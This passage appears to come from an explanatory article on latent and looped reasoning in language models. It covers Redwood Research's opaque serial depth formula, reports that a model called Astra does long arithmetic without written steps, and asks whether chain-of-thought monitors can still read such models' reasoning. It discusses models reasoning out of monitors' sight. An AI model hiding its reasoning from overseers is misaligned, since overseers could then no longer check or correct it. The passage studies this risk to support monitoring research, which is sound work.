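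What matters more is how much a model can compute between readable tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this as the longest chain of basic operations that doesn't pass through ordinary text. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Writing a longer chain of thought adds almost nothing, because every written token interrupts the hidden computation. In a Coconut model, the depth is multiplied by the number of latent steps, and in a looped model, the depth of the looped part is multiplied by the number of loops.

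According to Arike, Pachocki's statements put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. However, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, reports that Astra can follow far longer sequences of arithmetic than other OpenAI models without writing anything. The length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. The post considers whether Astra's loops share a key/value cache in a way that lets hidden results build up from one position to the next, as they do in Coconut, though its author acknowledges that the test alone proves nothing.

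A modest increase in depth might explain the arithmetic result. Arike cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, measures task length by how long people take, and comes from ordinary models rather than looped ones. It therefore shows only that the arithmetic result doesn't require a hidden channel.

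It is also unclear how much looping contributed to the fall in monitorability. In September, Pachocki said that the decline would continue for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. OpenAI's November study confirms that some architectural changes help models reason without writing their reasoning out.

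Looped models' hidden reasoning may be easier to translate into words. If training lets a model stop after any number of loops, its state after each loop has to be usable as a prediction of the next word. Hidden and written reasoning would then share a format to some extent, and a monitor could read the intermediate predictions. But when one commenter on Arike's post tried this with a version of Ouro, the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time, and many of the changes that did occur affected only the phrasing. Predictions of one word at a time are also much less informative than a written argument.

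### How far results from small models reach

The latent models in the controlled experiments have much less room for hidden computation than their design suggests. By Redwood Research's formula, GPT-2 Small has a depth of 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804 with 1,024 tokens of context, and six latent steps raise this to about 4,800. Some large open models that reason only in writing have depths of up to 17,000. Evidence that a small Coconut model stores readable numbers for a few steps therefore can't show that a frontier model would stay readable over thousands of steps.

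The specific mechanisms may not transfer to frontier models either. Most of these models learned from supplied solutions, or from answers to a single type of puzzle, while companies train frontier models with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. A four-layer search circuit is evidence that latent steps can support a search, but we can't use it to predict which method a much deeper model would learn.

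Small, fine-tuned Coconut models stopped needing their latent steps on ProsQA once they could find the answer while reading the question. OpenAI reports a parallel at the frontier, where better pretrained models can do more before they write. Extra steps, whether latent or written, reveal less about how a model solves a task once it can solve the task without them.

Even so, capable models may not write less overall. Commenting on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), nostalgebraist asks whether latent computation replaces written reasoning or adds to it. GPT-4 could solve some problems in one pass that GPT-3.5 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, but people kept using chain of thought and used the extra ability to attempt harder problems. A future model might likewise do the easier steps silently and write out the harder ones. Its text would still be worth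 reading, but a monitor would need to know which steps the model no longer writes down.
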